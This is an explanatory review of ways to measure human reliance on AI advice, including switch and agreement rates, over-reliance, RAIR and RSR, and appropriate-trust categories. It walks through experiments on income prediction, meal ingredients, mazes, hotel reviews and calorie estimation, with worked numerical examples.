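People who know a model's overall accuracy still can't tell which of its answers to doubt. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, therefore tested confidence scores for individual answers. They had 72 crowd workers predict whether people in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000, using eight facts such as age and occupation. After 20 practice cases, each participant judged 40 more, first giving an answer and then choosing whether to submit it or the model's. Half the participants saw the model's confidence score, expressed as how many times out of ten it was right about similar people. Zhang and colleagues had checked that these scores matched the model's accuracy. They drew equal numbers of cases from five bands of confidence between 50% and 100%.

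Half the participants saw the model's prediction before choosing whether to use it, and the other half chose without seeing it. The first group's switch rate was, as usual, the share of disagreements in which they chose the model's answer, while the second group's was the share of all 40 cases that they left to the model. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups' switch rates, but equal rates would not mean equal reliance. At a switch rate of 50%, someone in the first group who disagreed with the model on 12 cases would have chosen its answer over her own 6 times, while someone in the second group would have used its answer 20 times.

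Without scores, people switched about equally often in every confidence band. With scores, they switched much more often when the model's confidence was above 80%, but the scores made little difference below that. The interaction was significant for both rates, but much clearer for switching (*F* = 15.8) than for agreement (*F* = 3.82), where *F* compares the size of an effect with the variation expected from chance. By the covariation test, confidence scores therefore improved calibration.

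The scores did not significantly improve final accuracy, which was much the same with and without them. Participants were right about 65% of the time on their own, and the model was right 75% of the time.

Nine more participants saw explanations instead of scores, as bars showing how much each fact had pushed the prediction up or down. Their switch rate was about the same in every band, as it was for people who saw neither. Zhang and colleagues compared these two groups with the people who saw scores and found that the information shown had a significant effect on the switch rate (*p* = .028) but not on the agreement rate (*p* = .537). Nine people are too few to show that explanations don't help, but the more recent *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* also suggests that they don't. Its participants' accuracy rose to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer and was 48.8%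 after they also saw its explanation, although the AI's own accuracy was about 76%.

### Why better calibration did not raise accuracy

Following the advice can change the outcome only when the person and the AI disagree, and it helps only if the AI is more often the one who is right. Suppose there are 100 cases in which the AI is confident and 100 in which it is unsure (the figures are invented):

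| | Only the AI is right | Only the person is right | Change in switch rate | Change in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI confident | 12 | 2 | up 30 points | 0.3 × (12 − 2) = +3 |
| AI unsure | 22 | 17 | down 30 points | −0.3 × (22 − 17) = −1.5 |

The person's reliance now varies much more with the AI's confidence, but she gets only 1.5 more answers right out of 200. When the AI's confidence is high, she and the AI seldom disagree, so switching more often gains her little. When its confidence is low, the cases are hard for her too, and her own answer is no more likely to be right than the AI's.

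Zhang and colleagues explain their own result in much the same way. The cases that were hard for the model were also hard for people, who were less accurate than the model in every confidence band. To give some participants an advantage, they showed them marital status and withheld it from the model, but this made little difference. They suggest that calibration might help more when people know things the AI doesn't. The experiment also had only nine people in each condition, so it could have missed a modest gain.

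People's decisions can also improve when their trust is poorly calibrated. Zhang and colleagues discuss an experiment by Lai and Tan on spotting deception, in which the AI was right 87% of the time and people alone 51%. Showing people the AI's accuracy or its explanations made them more willing to accept its answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. Their decisions still improved because the AI was so much more accurate than they were.

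The covariation test can penalise the best available policy. In the income experiment, a participant who always chose the model's answer could have expected to be right 75% of the time, well above the average person's 65%. But she would have counted as uncalibrated, because her reliance would not have varied with the model's confidence. Relying less on an AI when its confidence is low is sensible only if the person's own judgement is better in those cases.

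### The right rate on the wrong cases

Matching the overall agreement rate to the AI's accuracy is a weaker test still. Suppose an AI labels 80 of 100 hotel reviews correctly, and three people each agree with it on exactly 80. They can differ completely in which reviews those are:

| | Correct advice followed | Incorrect advice followed | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects only the wrong advice | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 100 |
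| Follows advice at random | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 68 |
| Rejects only right advice | 60 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 60 |

All three people agree with the AI exactly as often as it is right, but the third follows it every time it is wrong. A fourth person who accepts everything seems to rely on the AI too much, because her agreement rate is 100%. Yet she gets 80 reviews right, more than two of the three "well-calibrated" people.

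The switch rate has the same weakness, since a person who switches to the AI's answer in half of her disagreements may be doing so mostly when the AI is right or mostly when it is wrong. Testing whether people follow the AI more when it is more confident helps only in part. Someone may follow it more at 90% confidence than at 60% and still be unable to tell its right answers from its wrong ones at either level.

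Defenders of these rates can reply that they measure reliance and shouldn't be expected to do more. Ibrahim and colleagues treat agreement, switching and weight of advice as descriptions of how people rely on AI, and treat whether that reliance is appropriate as a harder question. Researchers have also usually reported other measures alongside these rates. Yin and colleagues collected trust ratings, and Zhang and colleagues measured final accuracy, which showed that better calibration had not improved decisions.

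The reply holds for the formulas themselves, but not for every use of them. Zhang and colleagues treated the covariation of reliance with confidence as evidence of calibrated trust, which goes beyond describing reliance. It is also hard to tell how often researchers use the rates alone. The review by Raees and Papangelis excluded papers that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching, so all eight of its papers that reported agreement rates also reported a measure that depends on whether the advice was correct, such as over-reliance or RAIR. To distinguish the three people in the table, a researcher has to know which advice was wrong and count those trials separately, and so loses the convenience of a measure that needs no correct answer.

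## Following correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice

The most common definition of appropriate reliance is to follow the AI when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. A researcher who knows the correct answers can sort every trial into one of four outcomes:

- appropriate agreement, when the advice is right and the participant follows it;
- appropriate disagreement, when the advice is wrong and the participant rejects it;
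- over-reliance, when the advice is wrong and the participant follows it;
- under-reliance, when the advice is right and the participant rejects it.

Over all trials, the two kinds of error are

over-reliance = trials in which wrong advice was followed ÷ all trials

under-reliance = trials in which right advice was rejected ÷ all trials

Take again the participant who switches to the AI's answer on 22 of her 44 disagreements in 100 hotel reviews. As before, she is right on 60 reviews by herself and the AI on 80, so that only the AI is right on 32 and only she is right on 12. Suppose that 18 of her switches fall among the 32 and the other 4 among the 12. Her final answers then divide like this:

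| | AI right (80 reviews) | AI wrong (20 reviews) |
|---|---|---|
| She ends with the AI's answer | 66 | 12 |
| She ends with the other answer | 14 | 8 |

Her over-reliance is 12% and her under-reliance is 14%.

On a task with two possible answers, the two appropriate outcomes add up to something familiar. If she follows right advice, her final answer is right. If she rejects wrong advice, the only answer left is the right one. So

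appropriate agreement + appropriate disagreement = 66% + 8% = 74% = final accuracy

When a question has only two possible answers, saying that 74% of participants' reliance was appropriate is the same as saying that 74% of their final answers were correct. The measure adds information only by dividing the remaining 26% into over-reliance and under-reliance. With more than two possible answers, appropriate reliance and accuracy can differ, because a person can reject wrong advice and still give a different wrong answer.

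Researchers also divide by different totals. Many divide the number of times she followed wrong advice by the number of trials with wrong advice, which gives 12 ÷ 20, or 60%. This measure describes her behaviour better than dividing by all trials. If the AI improved to 90% accuracy and she still followed 60% of its wrong advice, her over-reliance over all trials would fall from 12% to 6%, though she would be no better at spotting errors. Dividing by all trials is more useful for estimating how many mistakes will get through. The formula in the appendix to the review by Raees and Papangelis counts only right first answers that became wrong and divides them by all initial disagreements, which gives 4 ÷ 44, or 9%.

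### Making people think before they accept

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, measured the share of the AI's wrong advice that people followed. They suspected that people seldom examine each piece of advice and instead form a general impression of how good the AI is. If so, adding an explanation won't help much, because people won't study it. As a remedy, they borrowed cognitive forcing functions from medicine. These interrupt a quick judgement at the moment of decision, for example with a checklist or a compulsory pause before a diagnosis.

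Participants looked at pictures of meals. They had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with one that was low in carbohydrate but similar in flavour, choosing each time from about ten options. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove in 75% of the meals. In the others, it missed that ingredient and suggested replacing the one with the next most carbohydrate, which was already low in carbohydrate.

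In one design, people worked without the AI. In others, they saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately, and one of these also showed the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The remaining three designs used cognitive forcing, which made people click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer first. The analysis included 199 participants. Each answered two blocks of 12 scored questions, usually with a different design in each block, and the AI was wrong on three questions per block.

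When the AI was wrong about which ingredient to remove, people's choices were as follows:

| | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the wrong suggestion | 64% | 48% | – |
| Made a different mistake | 27% | 26% | – |
| Chose the right ingredient | 8% | 27% | 49% |

When only the first choice was counted, forcing people to think reduced over-reliance from 64% in the ordinary design to 48%, a statistically significant drop. For the full decision, which also included choosing a replacement, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which was not significant. These figures may be so much lower because people had to match the AI on both choices to count as having followed it. An experimenter could therefore accurately report over-reliance in the ordinary design as either 64% or 30%.

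Cognitive forcing did not improve decisions overall. Across all questions, people found the right ingredient 57% of the time with it and 56% without it, and got the full decision right 33% of the time with it and 35% without it. Since cognitive forcing helped people when the AI was wrong, they must have done worse with it when the AI was right. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the averages imply that when it was right, people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time in the ordinary designs and 67% with cognitive forcing. These two figures are approximate because Buçinca and colleagues adjusted their averages for differences between participants, but they still show why a fall in over-reliance can't count as an improvement until the researcher has also looked at under-reliance.

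The study also divided participants by need for cognition, a personality trait that describes how much someone enjoys mental effort. In the ordinary designs, people high in the trait followed the wrong suggestion 77% of the time, compared with 50% for people low in it. The second group looks much less over-reliant, but it found the right ingredient about as often as the first (9% against 8%) and made more mistakes of its own. With ten options, careless answers will lower a person's over-reliance score.

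### Deciding whether to check

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people accept wrong advice even when they have an explanation because they weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. For example, an explanation of an answer about a text may take as long to read as the text itself. People then have little reason to check, so it isn't surprising that explanations made no difference.

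Suppose an AI is wrong on one maze in five, and a person who checks its answer by solving the maze herself always finds the right exit. Checking raises her chance of being right from 80% to 100%. That is worth 0.2 cents to her if a right answer earns 1 cent, and 10 cents if it earns 50 cents. If she would want 5 cents for the effort of solving a maze, she will check only when a right answer earns 50 cents.

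Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this account in five studies with 731 people. Participants judged which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was normally right 80% of the time. The easy mazes were grids of 10 by 10 squares, the medium ones 25 by 25 and the hard ones 50 by 50. Some people saw only the AI's chosen exit, while others also saw its path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it closely could catch the error without solving the maze.

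In the first study, of 340 people, the highlighted path reduced over-reliance on the AI in hard mazes but made no detectable difference in easy or medium ones. Accuracy on the hard mazes also rose, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. The rise in accuracy is useful evidence because a fall in over-reliance alone could mean that people had become more suspicious of all advice.

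The next two studies varied how hard the explanation was to check. Another 170 people got the AI's path in words ("left, up, right, up...") and had to trace it on the maze themselves. They over-relied more than people who saw the highlighted path, and about as much as people who saw no explanation. In an exploratory test, 15 people saw a path that turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of them followed the AI when it was wrong.

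Also as predicted, 114 people working on hard mazes over-relied on the AI less when the bonus for each right answer was 50 cents rather than 1 cent. In the last study, 76 people put a higher financial value on explanations when the mazes were harder and when the explanations were easier to understand.

These studies are good evidence that over-reliance depends on how much effort checking takes, but mazes are especially likely to produce that result. Anyone can see when a path goes through a wall, and such a path is certainly wrong. If an AI highlights the word "luxurious" in a hotel review to explain why it thinks the review is fake, the highlight gives people no such clear sign of an error. The blue path is even less typical, because a system that can mark its own errors so clearly could presumably correct them.

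The results also change what we can conclude about a person from an over-reliance score. Someone may follow wrong advice because she believed it, or because she judged that checking it wasn't worth a fifth of a cent. Both cases count equally as over-reliance, so some researchers object to judging reliance by whether the advice turned out to be correct.

### Mistakes people would have made anyway

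The participant who judged the hotel reviews ended up with the AI's wrong answer on 12 reviews. On 8 of them she had already given that answer before she saw the advice, so the advice caused only 4 mistakes. Her final answer matched the AI's right answer on 66 reviews, but on 48 of those her first answer was already right, so the advice corrected only 18 mistakes.

Suppose she had never looked at the advice. All her first answers would stand, and 60 would be right. She would match the AI's answer on 8 of the 20 reviews it got wrong, so her over-reliance would be 40% by the formula that divides by the number of times the advice was wrong. She would differ from the AI on 32 of the 80 reviews it got right, so her under-reliance would also be 40%. Both scores would measure her skill at judging reviews, since she would not have relied on the AI at all.

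Schemmer and colleagues' (2023) main objection to the usual counts of correct advice followed and incorrect advice rejected, as Raees and Papangelis describe it, is that a researcher can't know whether someone who follows correct advice recognised that it was correct or merely had the same opinion. Schemmer and colleagues define appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. They also see an ethical difference between a doctor who abandons a correct diagnosis because of an AI's advice and one who would have missed the disease without the AI.

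Some experimenters had already taken steps to limit the problem. Vasconcelos and colleagues chose mazes with four exits partly because someone guessing between two answers will match wrong advice half the time, while someone guessing among four will match it a quarter of the time. Buçinca and colleagues included people who worked without the AI, which makes it possible to estimate how much harm the wrong advice did. On the questions where the AI was wrong, 49% of people without it found the right ingredient, compared with 8% of those who saw its suggestion at once. The wrong advice therefore reduced the share of right answers by about 41 percentage points, or about 22 points with cognitive forcing.

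If we count only the mistakes that people would not have made without the AI's advice, cognitive forcing cut the harm from wrong advice by nearly half. Over-reliance, which also includes mistakes they would have made anyway, fell by only a quarter, from 64% to 48%. So the objection doesn't undermine the finding, and if anything the intervention looks better by the narrower count. It still made people worse at using correct advice.

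### Two ratios for disagreements

Schemmer and colleagues avoid the problem by counting only trials in which the person and the AI first disagreed and one of them was right. There are two kinds of these, and each gets its own ratio. In the code used earlier, with 1 for right, 0 for wrong and the order first answer, advice, final answer, relative AI reliance is

RAIR = (0, 1, 1) ÷ [(0, 1, 1) + (0, 1, 0)]

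where each code stands for the number of trials with that pattern. Out of all the trials in which she was wrong and the AI was right, this is the share in which she changed to its answer. For the participant with the hotel reviews, it is 18 ÷ 32, or 56%. Relative self-reliance is

RSR = (1, 0, 1) ÷ [(1, 0, 1) + (1, 0, 0)]

RSR is the share of trials in which she kept her answer, out of those in which she was right and the AI was wrong. Here it is 8 ÷ 12, or 67%. Someone who never looks at the advice has a RAIR of 0% and an RSR of 100%, which describes that person much better than 40% over-reliance did.

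On a task with two possible answers, the two ratios come from splitting the switch rate by whether the AI was right. When the AI was right, the participant switched in 56% of disagreements, which is her RAIR. When it was wrong, she switched in 33%, which is 100% minus her RSR. The average of these two switch rates, weighted by the 32 and 12 trials in each group, is her overall switch rate of 50%.

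Schemmer and colleagues plot RAIR and RSR as a point on a square, with RAIR on the horizontal axis and RSR on the vertical. The top right corner is the ideal, where a person always accepts advice that would correct her answer and never accepts advice that would make it wrong. They consider this ideal mostly theoretical, because some of an AI's errors are random and nobody could detect them. A person who never switches to the AI's answer is in the top left corner, and one who always switches is in the bottom right. Someone in the bottom left corner makes the wrong choice every time.

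The diagonal between "never switch" and "always switch" is worth adding to the plot. A person who switches in 40% of disagreements, whether the AI is right or wrong, has a RAIR of 40% and an RSR of 60%. At any other fixed rate of switching, the two still add up to 100%. So everyone on this line is failing to tell right advice from wrong, and

discrimination = RAIR + RSR − 100%

measures how far above it a person is. The participant with the hotel reviews scores 56 + 67 − 100 = 23 points, the same as the gap between her two switch rates. An intervention that moves people along the line has made them more willing to switch, or less, without making them any better at choosing when.

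### What explanations did on each axis

Schemmer and colleagues used the two ratios in an experiment with 200 people, one of whom they later excluded. Participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with an AI's verdict. For about half the participants, the screen also highlighted the words that had most influenced the verdict. Everyone judged 16 reviews and earned 12 cents for each right answer. The AI was right 86% of the time in general, but the researchers picked the 16 reviews so that it was wrong on half of them. They did not tell participants how accurate the AI was.

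| | Verdict only | Verdict with highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| RSR | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

The highlighted words raised RAIR by about 9 points, which was barely significant (*p* = .05). RSR fell by 2 points, which was not significant (*p* = .54). Schemmer and colleagues concluded that the explanations had reduced under-reliance and had not simply made people readier to accept advice, because that would also have lowered RSR significantly. The change in accuracy supports this conclusion. The advice raised accuracy by 2.5 points for people who saw explanations and lowered it by 1.6 points for people who did not, a significant difference (*p* = .02).

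They also took the control group's RSR of 72% as a sign that people could tell when the advice was wrong. That is harder to accept, because those participants switched in 28.1% of disagreements when the AI was wrong and 29.6% when it was right. Their discrimination was therefore 1.5 points, and their high RSR came from a general reluctance to switch. With explanations, discrimination was 8.3 points. Each of the four ratios has a standard error of about 3 points. If those errors are independent, the improvement of almost 7 points has a standard error of about 6 points, so chance could easily have produced it. A significant change on one axis and a non-significant change on the other don't establish that people became better at telling good advice from bad.

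The selection of reviews also complicates the conclusion that people relied too little on the AI. People were right about 55% of the time alone, and the AI was right on 50% of the reviews they saw. If their errors were independent of the AI's, the AI would be right in about 45% of disagreements. A participant who always kept her own answer would have done slightly better than one who always switched to the AI's. Their reluctance to switch was therefore quite reasonable as a policy, even though they rejected a great deal of correct advice by the formula's measure.

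### Whether the AI helped or harmed

Raees and Papangelis call the usual counts the traditional view, and they call RAIR and RSR the appropriateness view. They describe a third, the dominance view of Cabitza and colleagues (2023), in which researchers judge whether the AI's influence on the person improved or harmed the decision. An AI may save a doctor from an error, or it may gradually lead her to defer to it and repeat its mistakes. Researchers have used this view mostly for high-stakes decisions, such as the medical diagnoses that Cabitza and colleagues studied.

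According to *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), the dominance view measures influence with odds ratios, whereas the appropriateness view uses proportions. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. For example, the participant with the hotel reviews is right on 60 of 100 before the advice, so her odds of being right are 60 to 40, or 1.5. Afterwards she is right on 74, so her odds are 74 to 26, or about 2.8. The odds ratio is the second figure divided by the first, or about 1.9. A ratio above 1 means the answers improved, and a ratio below 1 means they got worse.

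The same percentage-point gain in accuracy produces a larger odds ratio near the top of the scale. A rise from 50% to 55% gives an odds ratio of 1.2, while a rise from 90% to 95% gives one of 2.1. Medical researchers may want this weighting, because the second rise halves the number of errors and the first removes only a tenth of them.

Raees and Papangelis classify all eight patterns of right and wrong answers under the three views. In this table the patterns are grouped by who was right at the start:

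| At the start | Final answer | Code | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the AI right | Right | 0, 1, 1 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Only the AI right | Wrong | 0, 1, 0 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Only the person right | Right | 1, 0, 1 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
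| Only the person right | Wrong | 1, 0, 0 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Both right | Right | 1, 1, 1 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |
| Both right | Wrong | 1, 1, 0 | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Both wrong | Right | 0, 0, 1 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Both wrong | Wrong | 0, 0, 0 | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |

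In the pattern 0, 1, 1, a participant thinks a fake review is genuine, the AI tells her it is fake, and she changes her answer. This is appropriate reliance in the traditional view, correct AI reliance (which raises her RAIR) in the appropriateness view, and beneficial over-reliance in the dominance view. The AI's advice counts as helpful in all three, but "over-reliance" here seems to mean only that she gave up her own answer for the AI's. The term could therefore describe a mistake in one paper and a successful correction in another.

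The three views classify 0, 0, 0 differently. In this case the person's first answer, the AI's advice and the final answer are all wrong. For example, a participant thinks a fake review is genuine, the AI agrees, and she keeps her answer. In the traditional view, she has over-relied on the AI. In the appropriateness view, the trial doesn't count, because it doesn't show whether she relied on the AI or on herself. In the dominance view, this is detrimental reliance, although her answer was already wrong before the AI agreed. Calling it harm assumes that the AI's agreement stopped her from reconsidering, which may well happen but can't be determined from the three answers.

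The traditional and dominance views both rate a pattern by whether it ends with a right answer. Patterns that do are appropriate in one view and beneficial in the other, and patterns that end with a wrong answer are inappropriate or detrimental. The two views differ only in how they describe the way the person reached the answer. Only the appropriateness view sets aside half the patterns.

The eight patterns may not be enough when the AI explains its advice, because the explanation can also be wrong. Raees and Papangelis note that Morrison and colleagues (2024) extended the appropriateness view to cover such explanations. For example, an AI can identify a bird correctly but give a false reason, or misidentify the bird but describe its markings accurately. A person who rejects a correct identification because she noticed the false reason has been careful, but the trial still lowers her RAIR.

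### The price of counting only disagreements

Each disagreement counts toward either RAIR or RSR, so each ratio uses fewer trials than the switch rate and is even less reliable when trials are few. For the participant with the hotel reviews, RSR uses only 12 of the 100 trials. In the experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, the average person would have had about four trials for each ratio. Researchers can average over a large group, but these ratios are a poor way to assess an individual unless she does a great many trials.

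Each person's ratio also comes from a different set of cases. An expert is wrong only on hard reviews, so her RAIR depends on whether she accepts correction on those, while a beginner's depends on many easier ones. If the expert has the lower RAIR, she may be more stubborn, or the advice on her reviews may have been harder to verify. This is less of a problem when experimenters compare randomly assigned groups, because the groups should be equally skilled at the start. An explanation shown after the first answer can't affect that answer, but people may learn from explanations and do better on later reviews.

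On tasks with many possible answers, the ratios also omit trials in which the person and the AI disagree and are both wrong. There could be many such trials in a task like choosing an ingredient from a list of ten.

RAIR and RSR leave out trials in which the person and the AI initially agree, because the data can't show whose judgement the person relied on. Schemmer and colleagues add that if both were wrong and the person then finds the right answer, this has more to do with collaboration than reliance. These are good reasons to leave such trials out of a measure of discrimination, but the trials still matter. A hospital may use AI as a second reader to catch what its doctors miss. If the AI confirms a doctor's mistake and the mistake goes through, the system has failed, but the failure doesn't change RAIR or RSR. The hospital would also need to look at final accuracy.

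Asking participants for an answer before showing them the AI's suggestion may reduce the over-reliance that the experiment is meant to measure. Buçinca and colleagues used this step as one of their designs for making people think harder, and every two-stage experiment includes it. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that people may have held on to their first answers, which could partly explain why RAIR was so low in their experiment. For settings where people see the advice immediately, they propose using the answers of people who worked without AI to build a model that predicts what each participant would have said. They admit that this is also an approximation, and a poor model would put trials in the wrong category.

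### Two numbers or one

A researcher who wants to know which of two designs is better will often find that one has the higher RAIR and the other the higher RSR. Suppose people using one design follow the AI readily, with a RAIR of 80% and an RSR of 40%, and people using the other resist it, with 50% and 80%. There are several ways to combine the ratios. Discrimination, as defined above, gives them equal weight. Another method is to take the share of right final answers among initial disagreements, which Raees and Papangelis list as a measure that some experimenters use. It weights each ratio by how often its situation arises:

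| | RAIR 80%, RSR 40% | RAIR 50%, RSR 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 20 points | 30 points |
| Right answers in 44 disagreements, with the AI right in 32 | 30.4 | 25.6 |
| Right answers in 44 disagreements, with the AI right in 12 | 22.4 | 31.6 |

People using the second design are better at telling good advice from bad. They still get fewer answers right when the AI is usually the better judge, because they lose more correct answers by resisting its advice than they gain by telling good advice from bad. With the same two pairs of ratios, either design can therefore lead to more correct answers, depending on how often the AI is right.

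Schemmer and colleagues propose a different solution. They keep the ratios as a description of how people rely on the AI, and decide whether that reliance is appropriate by what it achieves. In their experiment the requirement was complementary performance, which means that the person with the AI does better than either would alone. Provided that nothing changes on the trials where the two agree, the person and AI together beat the AI alone when

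RSR × (trials in which only the person is right) > (1 − RAIR) × (trials in which only the AI is right)

The left side is what the person contributes by holding on to her right answers, and the right side is what she loses by rejecting right advice. By the same reasoning, they beat the person alone when

RAIR × (trials in which only the AI is right) > (1 − RSR) × (trials in which only the person is right)

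The participant with the hotel reviews meets the second condition, since 18 is greater than 4, but fails the first, since 8 is less than 14. She got 74 answers right, which is more than the 60 she would have got alone but fewer than the 80 the AI would have got without her. By this test her reliance was not appropriate, and neither was that of the people in the experiment, whose accuracy with the AI did not differ significantly from their accuracy without it.

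Whether someone passes this test depends heavily on how accurate the AI is. If the AI were right on 99 reviews in 100 and she were still right on 60, she would be right where the AI was wrong on fewer than one review, and the AI would be right where she was wrong on about 40. Even with a perfect RSR, she would need a RAIR above 98% to pass. Someone could use such a system very sensibly and still fail, because she would have almost no chances to correct it.

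There is a case for reporting RAIR and RSR separately, because rejecting right advice and accepting wrong advice can do very different amounts of harm. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that the appropriate levels of the two ratios may vary with the task. In screening for a dangerous disease, wrongly dismissing an alarm may lead to a death, while wrongly accepting one may lead to another scan. A designer who has both ratios, and knows how often each situation arises, can weight the two errors by the harm they would do in her application. If a paper gives only a combined score, she has to accept weights that someone else chose.

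## Choosing whoever is better at the task

A person may follow right advice while believing it is wrong, perhaps because she is tired or wants something else to blame if the answer turns out badly. RAIR still counts the trial in her favour, because it uses only her answers and the AI's. *Integrity-based Explanations for Fostering Appropriate Trust in AI Agents* (Mehrotra, Centeio Jorge and colleagues, 2024) proposed a measure that also includes what she believes. It applies to tasks that either the person or the AI must do, such as steering a car that has an autopilot. The measure compares who she believes is better at the task, who actually is better, and who she selects.

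### Belief, fact and choice

Let *T* be the person's trust in the AI for the task, and *B* her belief about her own trustworthiness. Let *W*(AI) and *W*(self) be how well each of them actually does it. The conditions are:

| Category | Her belief | The fact | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate trust | *T* > *B* | *W*(AI) ≥ *W*(self) | AI |
| Appropriate trust | *T* < *B* | *W*(self) ≥ *W*(AI) | Herself |
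| Over-trust | *T* > *B* | *W*(self) > *W*(AI) | AI |
| Under-trust | *T* < *B* | *W*(AI) > *W*(self) | Herself |
| Inconsistency with a good outcome | *T* < *B* | *W*(AI) ≥ *W*(self) | AI |
| Inconsistency with a good outcome | *T* > *B* | *W*(self) ≥ *W*(AI) | Herself |
| Inconsistency with a bad outcome | *T* > *B* | *W*(AI) > *W*(self) | Herself |
| Inconsistency with a bad outcome | *T* < *B* | *W*(self) > *W*(AI) | AI |

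Suppose the task is to estimate the calories in a dish from a photograph. These invented cases illustrate the five categories:

- Appropriate trust: she thinks the AI knows more about curry than she does, she selects it, and its estimate is closer.
- Over-trust: she thinks the AI knows more about curry and selects it, but her own estimate was closer.
- Under-trust: she thinks she knows more about pizza and selects herself, but the AI's estimate was closer.
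- Inconsistency with a good outcome: she thinks she knows more about pizza but lets the AI answer so that a mistake won't be her fault, and its estimate is closer.
- Inconsistency with a bad outcome: she thinks the AI knows more about curry but answers herself because she enjoys guessing, and the AI's estimate was closer.

When one of the two is better, the category depends only on whether her belief and her choice were right. If both were right, her trust was appropriate. If both were wrong, she over-trusted or under-trusted the AI. If only her choice was right, the result is an inconsistency with a good outcome, and if only her belief was right, it is an inconsistency with a bad outcome.

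Researchers who measured only belief would therefore count trust as appropriate in the person who knew the AI was better at curry but didn't let it answer, while those who measured only behaviour would count it as appropriate in the person who let the AI answer even though she thought she was better at pizza.

The argument for the new measure is that people may not keep making a good choice if it goes against what they believe. Someone who thinks she is better than the AI, but gives it a job because she is in a hurry, will probably do the job herself when she has more time. If the AI is better, she will then do the job worse than it would have. Researchers can't use agreement and switch rates to distinguish her from someone who chose the AI because she knew it was better.

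### The calorie experiment

Mehrotra and colleagues tested the measure with 160 people, each of whom saw photographs of 15 dishes from around the world. For each dish, participants rated their confidence and picked one of four calorie counts. An AI assistant then picked one, listed the ingredients it had recognised and explained its answer. Participants ticked a box if they thought the AI could estimate the dish's calories better than they could, and then chose whether to submit their own answer or the AI's. They gained 10 points for a right answer and lost 10 for a wrong one, and the top three scorers could win a €15 voucher.

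The AI was right on 11 of the 15 dishes, and it made its mistakes in the same rounds for every participant. On each dish, the researchers counted whoever was closer to the correct answer, the participant or the AI, as more trustworthy. In their example, the options are 25, 66, 97 and 143 calories, and the correct answer is 97. If the participant picks 66 and the AI picks 143, she is off by 31 and the AI is off by 46, so she is more trustworthy. She should therefore select herself, even though both answers are wrong and she would lose 10 points with either.

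There were four kinds of explanation, and 40 people saw each. The baseline explanation gave the source of the data, the calorie total and the AI's answer. The other three were meant to show integrity, which Mayer, Davis and Schoorman had named as a basis of trust alongside ability and benevolence. Integrity here means keeping to principles that the person doing the trusting accepts. The honesty explanations included how confident the AI was and what it couldn't identify. The transparency explanations described how it had reached its answer, for instance by finding a similar dish in its training data. The fairness explanations included warnings of possible bias. For an Indian curry, the warning was that all the people who had labelled its ingredients were from Western countries and none was a chef.

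The shares of trials in each category were as follows (they don't add up to exactly 100%):

| | Baseline | Honesty | Transparency | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriate trust | 41.8% | 43.3% | 41.0% | 55.2% |
| Inconsistency, good outcome | 32.7% | 28.5% | 30.2% | 21.8% |
| Inconsistency, bad outcome | 7.8% | 6.8% | 6.8% | 6.0% |
| Under-trust | 12.3% | 15.8% | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| Over-trust | 5.0% | 5.3% | 6.5% | 8.8% |

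Only the fairness explanations significantly increased the odds of appropriate trust over the baseline, by a factor of about 1.8 (*p* < .001). Length alone can't explain their advantage, because the honesty and transparency explanations were about as long. However, Mehrotra and colleagues concede that the fairness explanations may have been slightly more technical.

### Better choices or more consistent ones

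A choice is good, by this measure's standard, if the person selects whoever is at least as good on that dish, whatever she believes. The share of good choices is therefore appropriate trust plus inconsistency with a good outcome:

| | Baseline | Honesty | Transparency | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good choices | 74.5% | 71.8% | 71.2% | 77.0% |

Fairness explanations raised appropriate trust by 13.4 percentage points over the baseline but raised good choices by only 2.5 points. Each group made 600 choices, so even if we treat every choice as independent, the 2.5-point difference has a standard error of about 2.5 points and could easily be due to chance.

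Most of the gain in appropriate trust came from choices that would have been good anyway but now matched the belief the person had ticked. About 44% of good choices in the baseline group went against the stated belief (32.7 ÷ 74.5), compared with about 28% in the fairness group. Counting only good choices would have shown no clear benefit from the fairness explanations.

Mehrotra and colleagues' figures don't support their further suggestion that all the explanations helped to correct over-trust and under-trust. Both errors were slightly more common with honesty and transparency explanations than with the baseline. With fairness explanations, under-trust fell and over-trust rose, though neither change was significant. This pattern fits their suggestion that warnings about bias made people trust the AI more. One participant said that an AI that admitted its data were biased was more trustworthy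 than their own common sense.

### A different winner on the trust meter

Participants also had a trust meter that ran from 0 to 100 and started at 50. After each dish they saw the correct answer and could adjust the meter. On average the meter fell by about 15 points when the AI made a mistake after a right answer, and by about 35 points when it made two mistakes in a row.

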